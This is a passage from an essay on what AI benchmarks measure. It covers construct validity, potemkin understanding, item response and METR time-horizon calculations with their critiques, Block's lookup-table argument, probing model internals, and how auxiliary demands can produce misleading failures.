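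The theory describes people, though, and a model's abilities may be related differently. Freiesleben accepts this but replies that people will understand "reasoning" as they would if it described a person, so researchers should begin with the human meaning. That seems right, and it makes a mismatch useful to know about. If models' scores on syllogisms proved unrelated to their scores on planning, people should stop inferring one from the other. Such networks are also easier to test on models than on people, because few volunteers will sit 50 tests, while a researcher can run another benchmark on the same model at any time. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) checks 56 benchmarks for convergent and discriminant validity.

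Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, build on Kane's account instead. They write the inference from a benchmark as

M(F) ∧ A → I

which means that the scores M of a set of models F, together with assumptions A, imply the conclusion I. A researcher defines I, specifies A, gathers evidence for and against A, and then narrows I to what the evidence supports.

Their example is ImageNet, a set of images that a model must sort into fixed classes. To conclude only that a model will do about as well on new images from the same source, it is enough to have many test images that are drawn independently from that source and are independent of the model. Researchers usually want to conclude that the field is getting better at image classification. For that, they must also assume that success on ImageNet carries over to other sets of images, and that those sets represent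 image classification in general. Statistics alone can't support either assumption.

Freiesleben, who worked on both papers, accepts that the two accounts can complement each other. A school choosing a model to help with mathematics homework could rely on a validity argument alone, because it can describe the homework exactly. A developer who claims that a model "can reason" also needs a theory of reasoning.

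### "Measuring what Matters"

Many benchmark papers offer neither a theory nor an argument. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced or substantially changed a language-model benchmark, and found that nearly half presented no evidence of construct validity. They started with 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and screening by GPT-4o mini left 522. A team of 29 expert reviewers then chose the final 445 and answered 21 questions about each.

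| What the paper did | Share of the 445 papers |
| --- | --- |
| Defined what it meant to measure | 78.2% |
| Presented evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared its results with similar benchmarks | 35.2% |
| Compared models with people | 32.4% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare scores | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

Of the definitions that papers did give, 47.8% were ones that other researchers would dispute. The exact percentages should be treated with some caution, because agreement between two reviewers coding the same paper averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The sample also leaves out the tests that companies run privately and everything published since 2024.

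A benchmark can miss part of what it claims to measure, as one of the review's examples shows. AIME is an American mathematics competition that pupils sit without calculators, so its questions use numbers that are easy to handle on paper. A benchmark that reuses these questions therefore doesn't test models on larger numbers, which Bean and colleagues note that language models handle poorly. In 12.3% of the reviewed papers, all the questions came from readily available data.

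A benchmark can also test skills other than the one it is meant to measure. About a fifth of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed required answers in a structured format such as JSON, a notation for data that programs can read. A model that solves the problem but misplaces a bracket may then be marked wrong. The researchers recommend testing the formatting separately and allowing retries.

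### Exams written for people

Benchmark developers have borrowed many exams written for people, including AIME. A pupil who passes a good exam usually understands the subject, but the same may not be true of a model. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that exams work for people because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways.

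Suppose that everyone who can't add either forgets to carry or multiplies by mistake. Then the single question 47 + 38 would find them all, because they would answer 75 or 1,786. Mancoridis and colleagues call a minimal set of questions with this property a keystone. In their notation, an interpretation of a concept is a function f that labels every relevant example as valid or invalid, and f* is the correct interpretation. A set of examples S is a keystone if any human interpretation that agrees with f* on S agrees with it everywhere.

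A model might have an interpretation that no person has. For example, it might add correctly only when both numbers are below 50. It would then pass the keystone by answering 85 but get 61 + 72 wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the sham villages of that name.

They state in their abstract that human exams are valid for models only if models' misunderstandings mirror human ones. Their formal argument supports a weaker claim. An exam can still detect a model's misunderstandings when they differ from people's, as long as none of them leads to the right answer on every question. An exam that works for people may therefore fail for models, but whether it does has to be tested by experiment.

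In their main experiment, Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models to define and then use 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy. The definitions were right 94.2% of the time. When a model had defined a concept correctly, it still misclassified just over a quarter of the examples, where guessing would get half wrong. It failed about 40% of the time when asked to write or edit an example. The published "potemkin rate" for classification is 0.55 because it doubles the error rate, so that guessing would score 1. In one case, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that it didn't.

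Giving a correct definition may not show understanding even in people, since a pupil can recite the quadratic formula without being able to apply it. To check this, Mancoridis and colleagues also required several correct classifications before they counted a model as having passed. This only modestly increased how often models got all ten further questions right. That standard is strict, though, since someone with an independent 93% chance of classifying each example correctly would meet it less than half the time.

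The tasks might also be too hard for people who understand the concepts. Mancoridis and colleagues reply with examples of failures that they think no such person would make. Giving people the same tasks would have been a better reply, since the argument depends on a difference between people and models.

The paper also tested whether models were consistent. Each model produced an example or a non-example of a concept, then judged in a separate query whether what it had produced was an example. GPT-4o contradicted itself about a third of the time, and o3-mini less than 2% of the time. The paper's conclusion that models hold conflicting versions of the same concept therefore fits GPT-4o much better than o3-mini.

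In an automated version of the test, models wrote new questions related to exam questions they had answered correctly, answered the new ones, and graded their own answers. About 31% of the time, a model rejected an answer it had written as correct or accepted one it had written as incorrect. Mancoridis and colleagues describe this figure as a lower bound on misunderstanding, because a model can also grade its own mistakes as correct. But it is a lower bound only if every disagreement comes from a misunderstanding, and some may be slips.

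These models are all old now, so their rates are a poor guide to current models, but the argument still applies. A correct definition from a pupil is good evidence of understanding because teachers have seen many pupils who could both define a concept and use it. For a new kind of model, someone has to check that being able to define a concept goes with being able to use it.

### Latent-ability models

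With results from many models on many questions, statisticians can estimate which abilities go together. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for human tests, gives each test-taker an unobserved (latent) ability and each question its own difficulty. The probability of a right answer is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the test-taker's ability and b is the question's difficulty. When θ equals b, the probability is 50%. The number a, called discrimination, is how sharply the probability rises with ability.

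Suppose two word problems are equally difficult (b = 1). One separates strong models from weak ones well (a = 2), but the other does so poorly (a = 0.5) because its wording confuses strong and weak models alike.

| Ability θ | Clear problem (a = 2) | Confusing problem (a = 0.5) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 12% | 38% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 88% | 62% |

A model with ability 2 is about 7.4 times as likely as one with ability 0 to answer the clear problem correctly, but only about 1.6 times as likely to answer the confusing one correctly. A plain percentage score counts both answers equally, while the item response estimate gives more weight to the clear problem. Item response estimates are also comparable across models that answered different questions, provided the questions are on the same scale.

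The formula defines θ only as whatever the questions have in common, which may not be reasoning. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that for language models it is often just model size. Among schoolchildren, vocabulary, long division and shoe size all increase with age. A statistical factor that accounted for all three would mostly reflect age, and calling it intelligence would be a mistake. Similarly, when researchers apply the factor models used for human abilities to benchmark scores, the main factor tends to correlate with the number of weights in the language model.

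Computer scientists use a different method, called observational scaling laws, which compresses a model's benchmark scores into a few numbers and uses them to predict its performance on other tasks. Kearns finds that the main number is again a stand-in for model size. The method also doesn't account for measurement error, so it fits the quirks of the benchmarks used to build it.

Kearns combines the two approaches in what he calls the structured capabilities model. In this model, size influences an AI system's abilities, and those abilities influence its scores, with some random error. He fitted all three kinds of model to results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public collection of benchmark scores. His model fitted the data better than the factor models after adjusting for complexity, and it no longer had a dominant factor for size. It also predicted scores on unseen benchmarks more accurately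 than the scaling-law method did.

The prediction result is the more important of the two, because an estimated ability that can explain only the scores it was calculated from is just a summary of those scores. Successful prediction still doesn't settle what to call the ability. That would require Freiesleben's network, or at least checking which tasks depend most on the ability.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

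METR avoids an abstract scale by measuring ability in human working time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced its time horizon because it was unclear what benchmark scores meant for the real world. In a March 2026 post on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) describes the calculation:

1. People with relevant skills do each task against the clock. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of 1, 2 and 4 hours give a task length of 2 hours. If there are no successful times, a researcher estimates the length.
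2. A model attempts each of about 230 tasks, usually eight times. Each attempt either passes or fails.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the model's success rate to task length. Similar tasks count for less individually, so that a large group of them doesn't dominate.
4. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log h − log t)))

where t is the task length, h is the 50% horizon and β is the steepness. Suppose a model has a horizon of four hours and β is 1. The odds of success are then simply h divided by t. For a one-hour task they are 4 to 1, or 80%, and for a 16-hour task they are 1 to 4, or 20%. The model's 80% horizon is therefore one hour. If β were 0.5, the curve would be flatter and the 80% horizon would be only 15 minutes, although the 50% horizon would still be four hours.

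This is the item response formula with log h as the ability and log t as the difficulty. But METR bases the difficulty on human times, whereas item response theory would estimate it from the models' results. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested that choice on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems by allowing a curved relation between human time and AI difficulty. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, the relation was nearly flat, so tasks that took people longer were barely harder for AI. Elsewhere it was close to a straight line on METR's logarithmic scale. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

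The estimates are also uncertain for the strongest models, because few tasks are long enough to challenge them. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours in early 2026. Cotra, who works at METR, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) and doesn't take the central number literally.

The shape of the fitted curve can even make better performance look worse. METR recalculated Opus 4.6's horizon as if the model had passed every attempt at tasks shorter than 15 minutes. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, although the 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours. Without failures on easy tasks, the best-fitting curve was steeper and crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

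### The November 2026 update

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported METR's latest results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set, and tasks that are more open-ended. According to Newsroom America's summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding.

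Newsroom America reports results from two of the tasks that needed judgement. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

Models also improved on these tasks. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" in designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. This is hard to reconcile with none of the designs being useful, unless a design could meet the bar without being useful. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

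These results bear on whether the time horizon measures the ability to do AI research. Research involves writing code, but also deciding what to study and judging whether an argument holds up. If the time horizon does measure research ability, then on Cronbach and Meehl's account, models with long horizons should do well at those things too. So far the relation looks weak. Training may be part of the reason. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the measures on which progress had accelerated were mostly in programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in those subjects, which makes it easier to train models on them with reinforcement learning.

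### Objections to the time horizon

Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the human completion times in METR's calculation are too long. METR recruited people mainly through its employees' professional networks and paid them by the hour, with bonuses for success and for being fastest. These people were working on unfamiliar code, and when METR ran a comparison, the engineers who maintained its own code finished the same tasks 5 to 18 times faster. A task listed as five hours might therefore take the right specialist less than one.

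Witkin is right that this makes the phrase "a 12-hour task" misleading, because it means 12 hours for a skilled newcomer. That may be a fair comparison for a company deciding whether to hire a contractor, but not for one with an expert already on the team.

METR did not comment on Witkin's article, but its March post is relevant to the objection. METR estimates there that 80% of individual human times are within about a factor of three of a task's true length. Correcting for this noise might lower the leading models' horizons by about 30%, though METR can't rule out a reduction of anywhere from zero to 60%. But the correction is for random error, so it would not remove a bias that made nearly everyone slow.

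Defenders of the graph reply that a constant bias would not affect the rate of progress. If every human time is five times too long, every horizon is too, and the doubling time stays the same. Witkin answers that the bias may be larger for long tasks, where expertise saves more time. Suppose horizons appear to rise from one hour to four in a year, but the four-hour tasks would really take two hours. Horizons would then have doubled once instead of twice.

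An outside analysis, ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), supports the defenders on most of this. It recalculated the results with the uncertainty in human times included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves were less certain, since a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because tasks that some people couldn't finish are harder than the successful times suggest. The analysis could not test whether METR had given harder tasks to stronger people, which could change the doubling time.

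Witkin also suspects that contamination from public tasks and solutions inflated the scores. METR found that removing the public tasks changes most models' 50% horizons by only 5% to 10%. The exception was Opus 4.6, whose horizon fell from about 12 hours to just over 7. Nearly all of that drop came from removing RE-Bench, whose five tasks are all public. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and Opus 4.6 is also strong on other optimisation tasks. METR therefore suspects that the horizon fell so far because a handful of tasks can have a large effect on the result.

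A harder objection to answer is that the tasks don't resemble ordinary work. METR itself notes that a program scores every task, no other agents are involved, little changes unless the model changes it, and single mistakes rarely do much harm. In the original study, no model succeeded more than 30% of the time on the messier half of the tasks. Newer models are far more capable, but they may still do worse on messy work than on tidy work. METR's new judgement tasks partly answer this objection, since they show how models do on work that can't be scored automatically.

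Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tries to measure the gap using figures OpenAI and Google published about their internal tasks. He calculates that, at an 80% success rate, horizons projected from METR's graph are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon for matching models and 41 times as long as Google's. For the strongest models in September, he compares a projected 26.7 hours with an OpenAI figure that works out to about 12 minutes.

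The projected horizons are estimates that Naam derived from an index combining scores on many benchmarks, not METR's own measurements, so some of the gap may come from the conversion. Real work also includes some requests that nobody could complete as written, a problem Naam discusses too. If 10% of the tasks are impossible, a model has to succeed on 89% of the others to reach 80% overall, and if more than 20% are impossible, no model can reach 80%. A company could estimate the size of this effect by giving its own engineers a sample of the failed tasks, with the same instructions and no chance to ask a colleague what was meant.

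## Whether it matters how a system reaches its answers

Two models could get the same score on every test anyone gives them, one by working out each answer and the other by looking it up. If an ability is only what a system reliably does, the two models have the same abilities. But words like "reasoning" and "understanding" seem to describe how someone arrives at an answer as well as the answer itself. If so, one model might have an ability that the other lacks.

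### Block's lookup table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argued against the idea that intelligence is just the ability to reply sensibly to whatever anyone types. By "intelligent" he meant having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than other people. He framed the idea in terms of capacity, so someone who is paralysed or pretending to be stupid still counts as intelligent. That makes this idea of intelligence close to the usual notion of an AI system's capability.

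Block's imaginary machine can hold a typed conversation for an hour. Its programmers first list every conversation of up to an hour in which one party's replies all make sense. To keep the personality consistent, they might write what his Aunt Bertha would say. When a user types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the user answers, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences, types the fourth sentence of one of them, and so on.

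The argument runs as follows:

1. There are only finitely many conversations that people could type in an hour, so a complete list of the sensible ones is possible in principle.
2. A machine that searches this list can reply sensibly to anything a user types.
3. If intelligence were just the capacity to reply sensibly, the machine would be intelligent.
4. The machine is not intelligent.
5. So intelligence is more than the capacity to reply sensibly, and depends partly on how a system produces its replies.

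Most of the dispute is about step 4. Block says that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", because if it makes a good pun, a programmer thought of that pun and put it in the list. But he thinks that if engineers gave a machine general methods for learning and solving problems, its intelligence would be its own, just as a child's is, however much the parents did to produce it. He adds that the list-searching machine would be no more intelligent if it had come into existence by accident. He ultimately denies that it is intelligent because searching a list is such simple processing.

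Block uses a story about chess to answer the complaint that he is giving "intelligent" a new meaning. Jones plays two grandmasters at once, taking black against the first and white against the second. He copies the first grandmaster's opening move in his game against the second, copies the second's reply in his game against the first, and continues this way until the games end. Anyone who found out would stop treating the games as evidence that Jones was a genius. So a performance can be misleading evidence of intelligence even in the ordinary sense of the word.

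### The size of the table

The most common objection is that no such table could exist. Block cites an estimate of about 10³⁰ grammatical 20-word English sentences and supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. An hour's conversation might contain 100 sentences, which gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe.

Block replies that his target is a claim about what intelligence is, and such a claim has to hold in imaginary cases too. He also suggests ways to shrink the table, such as restricting the conversation to the 850 words of Basic English or imitating a person who gets bored and rambles, but admits that these only postpone the explosion in size.

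In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson bases the objection on the resources the table needs, which grow exponentially with the length of the conversation. Someone could therefore require an intelligent system to manage with fewer. Block had considered a similar proposal and thought that accepting it meant conceding his point, since a limit on resources is a condition on how the system works. He is right, because anyone who adds that condition is no longer defining intelligence by behaviour alone.

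*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) turns the condition into a measure. For a lookup table, it divides the base-2 logarithm of the number of entries by the number of bits stored. A table of all 8,100 sums of two two-digit numbers that stores each answer in eight bits would score about 13 / 64,800, or 0.0002. A program that calculated the same sums from 1,000 bits of instructions would score about 0.013 by the same formula, 65 times as much. The paper gives a score of about 10⁻⁴⁰⁰ for a table covering every 100-word conversation in a vocabulary of 10,000 words.

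The size of a lookup table matters more when the question is what a test result shows. Shieber (2006) argues that, given weak assumptions about what anyone could build, the Turing test is good enough if we want statistical rather than logical proof. That seems right for long, open conversations. Nobody could build a table that covers an hour of talk, so an hour of sensible replies can't come from a complete table, though it could come from a mixture of stored fragments, shortcuts and some general method. The argument from size doesn't work for a test with a small range of possible questions, because a table of 8,100 sums, for example, would fit on any phone.

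Other critics accept the thought experiment but dispute Block's conclusion. *Behaviorism and psychologism* argues that the machine is unintelligent because of its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. Block did consider whether a question about the latest news might expose the machine, and replied that an intelligent castaway couldn't answer it either. Drew McDermott, in *On the Claim that a Table-Lookup Program Could Pass the Turing Test* (2014), attacks step 4. He argues that if a computer program could model a human mind, one could treat the table as an optimised version of that program, and anyone who credited the original with mental states should credit the optimised version too. But optimising a program can remove the property in dispute. For example, a printed table of logarithms gives the same answers as the person who calculated them, but doesn't calculate anything.

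### Abilities defined by results and by process

None of this casts doubt on an ability defined by its results. A program that puts any list of names into alphabetical order can sort, whether it swaps neighbouring names until none is out of place or splits the list in half, sorts each half and merges them. Block grants that his machine has the capacity to reply sensibly, unlike a two-way radio, which gives sensible replies only because someone at the other end hears the questions. He argues that this capacity doesn't establish that the machine thinks.

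Unlike some abilities, reasoning is partly defined by process. Saying that a juror reasoned her way to a verdict means that the evidence led her to it. A juror who tossed a coin might reach the same correct verdict without reasoning. Understanding is similar. For abilities like these, even a perfect record doesn't show whether the right kind of process produced the answers.

Eryk Salvaggio (2026) makes a similar distinction in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*. He denies that language models think, but accepts that a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to distinguish from one that can, because code either runs or doesn't. He would not say the same about consoling a lonely person, because in his view a model can produce consoling words, and the user may feel better, but it can't provide anyone's presence.

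Many words can be used either way. "It can add" may mean that a system gives correct sums or that it works them out. Harding and Sharadin would allow that a model with all 8,100 sums in memory can add two-digit numbers, while other philosophers say that a memorised table is no competence at all, because it can't deal with new cases. These views are less opposed than they sound, since the full table covers every two-digit sum and fails only outside that range. *Representation in large language models* (2025) illustrates this kind of failure with a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 and so can't give 13 × 12.

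Jones's chess has a similar limit. His method guarantees him one point from the two games, either a win and a loss or two draws, which is more than most club players could hope for against grandmasters. If one of the grandmasters leaves, Jones will probably lose to the other. So even someone who cares only about results has a reason to ask about the process, which may show when the good results will stop.

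### Mechanistic chauvinism

It is also a mistake to dismiss an ability just because its mechanism is unfamiliar. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, call this mechanistic chauvinism. People make this mistake when they accept that a model does as well as humans on a task but conclude that its solution can't be general only because its strategy differs from the human one.

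Their example is a model that has learned a general method of addition that people don't use. They would call the model competent because the method works on new numbers. Claude 3.5 Haiku may be a real case, since it adds by combining an estimate of the sum with a separate calculation of the last digit.

Millière and Rathkopf object to including human mechanisms in the definition of a competence, because that would settle by definition whether a model has the competence, which ought to be an empirical question. One might object that the human way of doing things is the proper standard, since humans provide the only undisputed example of thought and models learn from human writing. Millière and Rathkopf accept the human way as a place to start looking.

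Block thought a system could be intelligent without sharing our psychological mechanisms. He imagined Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and turn out to have very different mechanisms, and he thought it obvious that they would be intelligent. His argument rules out one kind of process, looking up answers in a table, but leaves open how many others would suffice. He couldn't supply a general test, saying only that the table lacks the "richness" that intelligence requires and that he wished he could say more about what this richness was. Millière and Rathkopf's criterion, that the method should be general and flexible, gives at least part of an answer, and people can investigate whether a system meets it.

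### Same verdicts, different grounds

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* (February 2026), Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus argued that behaviour similar to people's reveals nothing about whether the process behind it supports judgement or reliable generalisation. Their main evidence comes from ratings of news outlets, where, they write, language models often reached the same verdicts as people but used different criteria. They add that when the evidence was sparse or conflicting, people lowered their confidence or withheld judgement, while the models remained confident.

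They cite *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025), which supports only part of this. Six models, all now old, rated 2,286 English-language news outlets from the text of their homepages. The models agreed with NewsGuard's professional raters on 85% to 97% of the outlets that NewsGuard considered unreliable, but two models also rejected about a third of those it considered reliable. The study then compared 50 untrained people with a system of agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash. On the 27 Italian outlets that both assessed, the people's verdicts had almost no relation to NewsGuard's, and the agents rejected 77% of the outlets that the people trusted. The models therefore matched experts much better than they matched ordinary readers.

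The contrast over sparse evidence is less clear in the study. Participants answered yes or no to whether each site was reliable, and the main text reports no confidence ratings or withheld judgements. In the closest result, the models disagreed with one another about outlets that another rating service, Media Bias/Fact Check, had given medium credibility. Two of the models classified about three-quarters of these outlets as unreliable. This suggests trouble with borderline cases, but it doesn't show how the models' confidence compares with people's.

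People and agents both put factual accuracy first among their criteria, but the agents usually placed transparency about ownership in their top three, while people often placed it last. Professional fact-checkers also care about ownership, so it would be mechanistic chauvinism to think less of the models' method because of this difference.

A simpler experiment in the same study gives a better reason for doubt. Loru and colleagues gave the models only an outlet's web address. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the experts, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.78 with the address alone and 0.86 with the homepage, while GPT-4o mini scored 0.77 and 0.79. The models may have relied largely on what they had learned about each outlet's reputation. That is a sensible way to rate a well-known newspaper, but it would not help with a site that started last week. An experimenter could test whether models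 rely on reputation by showing them the same homepage under a trusted address, a notorious one and an invented one.

### The "Nature" commentary and its critics

In a *Nature* commentary the same month, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks took the opposite view, arguing that current language models already have general intelligence by reasonable standards. Erika Johnson, writing for their university, describes three tiers of evidence: adequate conversation, expert performance such as an olympiad gold medal, and revolutionary scientific discovery. The four judged that the best models had reached the first two tiers, and pointed out that few people reach the third.

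Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes an argument for relying on behaviour, which is that people do the same with one another. They judge whether a colleague understands from what she says and does, without looking inside her head. No single test is decisive, but the evidence accumulates.

In a comment under that article, the philosopher Tim Maudlin brought up the lookup table and denied that the two cases are alike, because people already know a lot about a colleague before she speaks, including that she has a human brain and isn't reading answers off a phone. He compared this with recognising fruit in a shop, where a glance is normally enough, but not if you know that someone has been making convincing imitations. Konigsberg (2026), in *Beyond Behavior*, adds that a shared nervous system, upbringing and evolutionary history all support the inference from a person's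 behaviour to her inner states.

This is a good reply to the claim that the evidence is the same in both cases. In Bayesian terms, a human speaker has much higher prior odds of understanding what she is saying, so the same conversation supports a more confident conclusion about her. It therefore takes more behavioural evidence to reach that conclusion about a machine, but this doesn't show that such evidence can never be enough. Maudlin goes further and says that language models are proof that an unintelligent system can produce good answers without being larger than the universe. But that assumes the models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

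Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, gives another reason for treating the cases differently. Engineers built language models to predict the next piece of text, and he thinks this known mechanism fully explains what the models do, without any appeal to intelligence. But prediction is the task developers first train a model to do, and *Representation in large language models* notes that describing this task does not specify which algorithm the model uses. To predict the text after "47 + 38 =", for example, a model could look up the sum or calculate it.

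Salvaggio objects that developers train models to produce humanlike language and then treat that language as a sign of thought. Such training weakens the evidence from conversation, since the model would probably sound human whether or not it understood anything. The objection applies less to results that require more than sounding human, such as a proof that a computer can check.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus discounted the proofs available in February, which solved isolated and sometimes obscure problems, as the product of rapid search and recombination of known techniques. Nine months later, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is neither isolated nor obscure. He had found the proof with Claude, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct. The objection about process still applies in principle, because a proof's validity doesn't depend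 on how it was found. But it is hard to describe a process that could contribute so much to a proof like this one, even with an expert's guidance, and still be shallow in any interesting sense.

### Looking inside the model

Researchers can see to some extent which process a model uses, which could make the dispute easier to settle. A language model represents its input as long lists of numbers called activations, which change from one layer to the next. Researchers can record these numbers and look for information in them.

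The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to read one fact from a model's activations. Suppose researchers record the activations on 5,000 two-digit sums. They use 4,000 of the sums to train a probe to tell whether the units digits add up to ten or more and so need a carry. Always answering "no" would be right about 55% of the time, so if the probe is right on 99% of the other 1,000 sums, the activations contain information about the carry.

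The model might not be using that information, though. The activations also represent the digits, and a powerful enough probe could learn to work out the carry from those. To find out, the researchers can alter the activations for 47 + 38 so that they indicate no carry, then let the model continue. If its answer changes from 85 to 75, the model was relying on that signal. If it still answers 85, it gets the carry from somewhere else.

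He, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects*, used probes to study what models represent about language. They used minimal pairs, which are sentences that differ in one respect. "Every child has studied" and "every child have studied" would test grammatical form, and "a robin can fly" and "a trout can fly" would test meaning. The probes, applied to activations at different layers, showed that models did better on form than on meaning. Further training to follow instructions improved the models' performance but barely changed what the probes could detect. He, Nie and colleagues call the probe results competence, which overstates what they show, since a probe can find information that the model never uses.

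In 2025, Anthropic researchers used an intervention to test whether Claude 3.5 Haiku was using an intermediate step to answer a question. They asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the model answered Austin. Inside the model, they found features for Dallas being in Texas, followed by others for the capital of Texas being Austin. When they replaced the Texas features with features for California, the answer changed to Sacramento. The intermediate step therefore helped produce the answer, which is good evidence that the model was reasoning in two steps on this question rather than retrieving a stored answer, as Block's table would.

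### Predicting untested cases

Knowing how a system reaches its answers improves prediction when the possible mechanisms agree on the cases already tested but disagree on the ones that matter. For example, two models could have identical scores on every question asking for the current capital of the state that contains a given city. One might identify the state and then recall its capital, while the other has stored a separate answer for each city. If Texas moved its capital to Houston and a user mentioned this in the prompt, the first model should answer Houston for Dallas, El Paso and every other Texan city. The second might correct its answers only for the cities the user named.

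Millière and Rathkopf describe a clearer case from work by Neel Nanda and colleagues on a small model trained to do modular addition, which is addition that wraps round, as when five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. The model first memorised its training examples, then formed a circuit that carried out a general method. Its scores on new sums remained poor because the memorised answers interfered, and improved only when later training removed them. Before then, someone who saw only the scores would have concluded that the model had learned nothing general, although examining the new circuit would have given grounds to expect the improvement.

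Finding a general method inside a model doesn't guarantee that the model will use it next time. Millière and Rathkopf also describe later work that found several circuits for the same task running side by side in fully trained models, some more approximate than others. To predict a model's answer from its mechanism, we therefore need to know which circuit will determine its output on the new input. The Dallas intervention shows what happened on one question, and the model might still answer from memory about a city that its training data often mentions alongside the state capital.

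For many purposes, testing a model on past cases is simpler than inspecting its internals. If a company wants to know whether a model can total its invoices, and next month's invoices will look like last month's, testing it on a few hundred old ones will predict its success rate better than anything researchers could currently learn from its activations. Inspection is more useful when the new cases are too rare, expensive or dangerous to try, or when nobody knows yet what they will be.

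## What failure shows, and how evaluators look for ability they have missed

If a model totals nearly all of a company's old invoices correctly, the company can expect it to do about as well on next month's. If it gets most of them wrong, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may be unable to add up an invoice, or it may have misread the scans, run out of space to work through the sum, or given the right total in a form that the scoring program rejected.

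It is easier to show that an AI system has a capability than to show that it lacks one. A system has a capability if it reliably succeeds under some suitable conditions, so one well-controlled set of successes is enough to establish it. Showing that a system lacks a capability requires ruling out success under all suitable conditions, including those nobody has thought of. Failures are therefore evidence against a capability only if the conditions were good enough for the system to show it.

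Suppose a tester thinks there is a 50% chance that a model can total invoices, and that a model without this ability would always fail the test. If the test is so awkward that a capable model would fail it 60% of the time, a failure lowers the probability only to 37.5%. If the tester fixes the awkward parts, so that a capable model would fail only 5% of the time, a failure lowers the probability to about 5%.

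### Demands unrelated to the ability

Millière and Rathkopf use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the assumption that a model that fails a test of some competence must lack it. They point out that psychologists who study people worry about misleading failures as well as misleading successes, while AI researchers worry almost entirely about the successes. They suspect this focus comes from a reasonable wish not to credit models with human qualities too readily.

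One common cause of misleading failures is an auxiliary demand, something a task requires besides the ability it is meant to test. Hu and Frank found an example in tests of grammar. An evaluator can show a model "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" and ask it to reply with the number of the better sentence, or compare the probabilities the model assigns to the two sentences. Comparing probabilities often gave better results, because it didn't require the model to make an explicit judgement about grammar.

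Auxiliary demands can also make comparisons with people unfair. In one study, people did better than language models on sentences with several clauses nested inside one another, but only the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced.

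It isn't always clear whether a demand is auxiliary. GPT models did much worse on Lewis and Mitchell's letter puzzles when the alphabet was reordered, but people did not. Webb and colleagues replied that the altered puzzles require counting letter positions, which those models did badly without a tool for running Python code. If that is right, giving the models the tool should remove most of the difference. A critic could still say that tracking positions is part of making this kind of analogy, in which case the models' failure does count against them. The test can't settle that disagreement, because it is about what "analogical reasoning" should include.

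Testers can check for an auxiliary demand with a control task that has the same demand but is otherwise easy. For the invoices, they could give the model the correct totals and ask it only to return them in the required format. If it fails at that, its earlier failures are very weak evidence about whether it can add.

Missing or faulty tools cause the same problem in higher-stakes tests. In the Mythos 5.2 exercise on bacteriophages and rare earths, no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, according to the passages of the system card that Mowshowitz quotes. The teams' trouble with the product and its tools may explain part of the low scores. But the card also describes pervasive errors of judgement, such as overestimating how novel an idea was, which better software would probably not fix.

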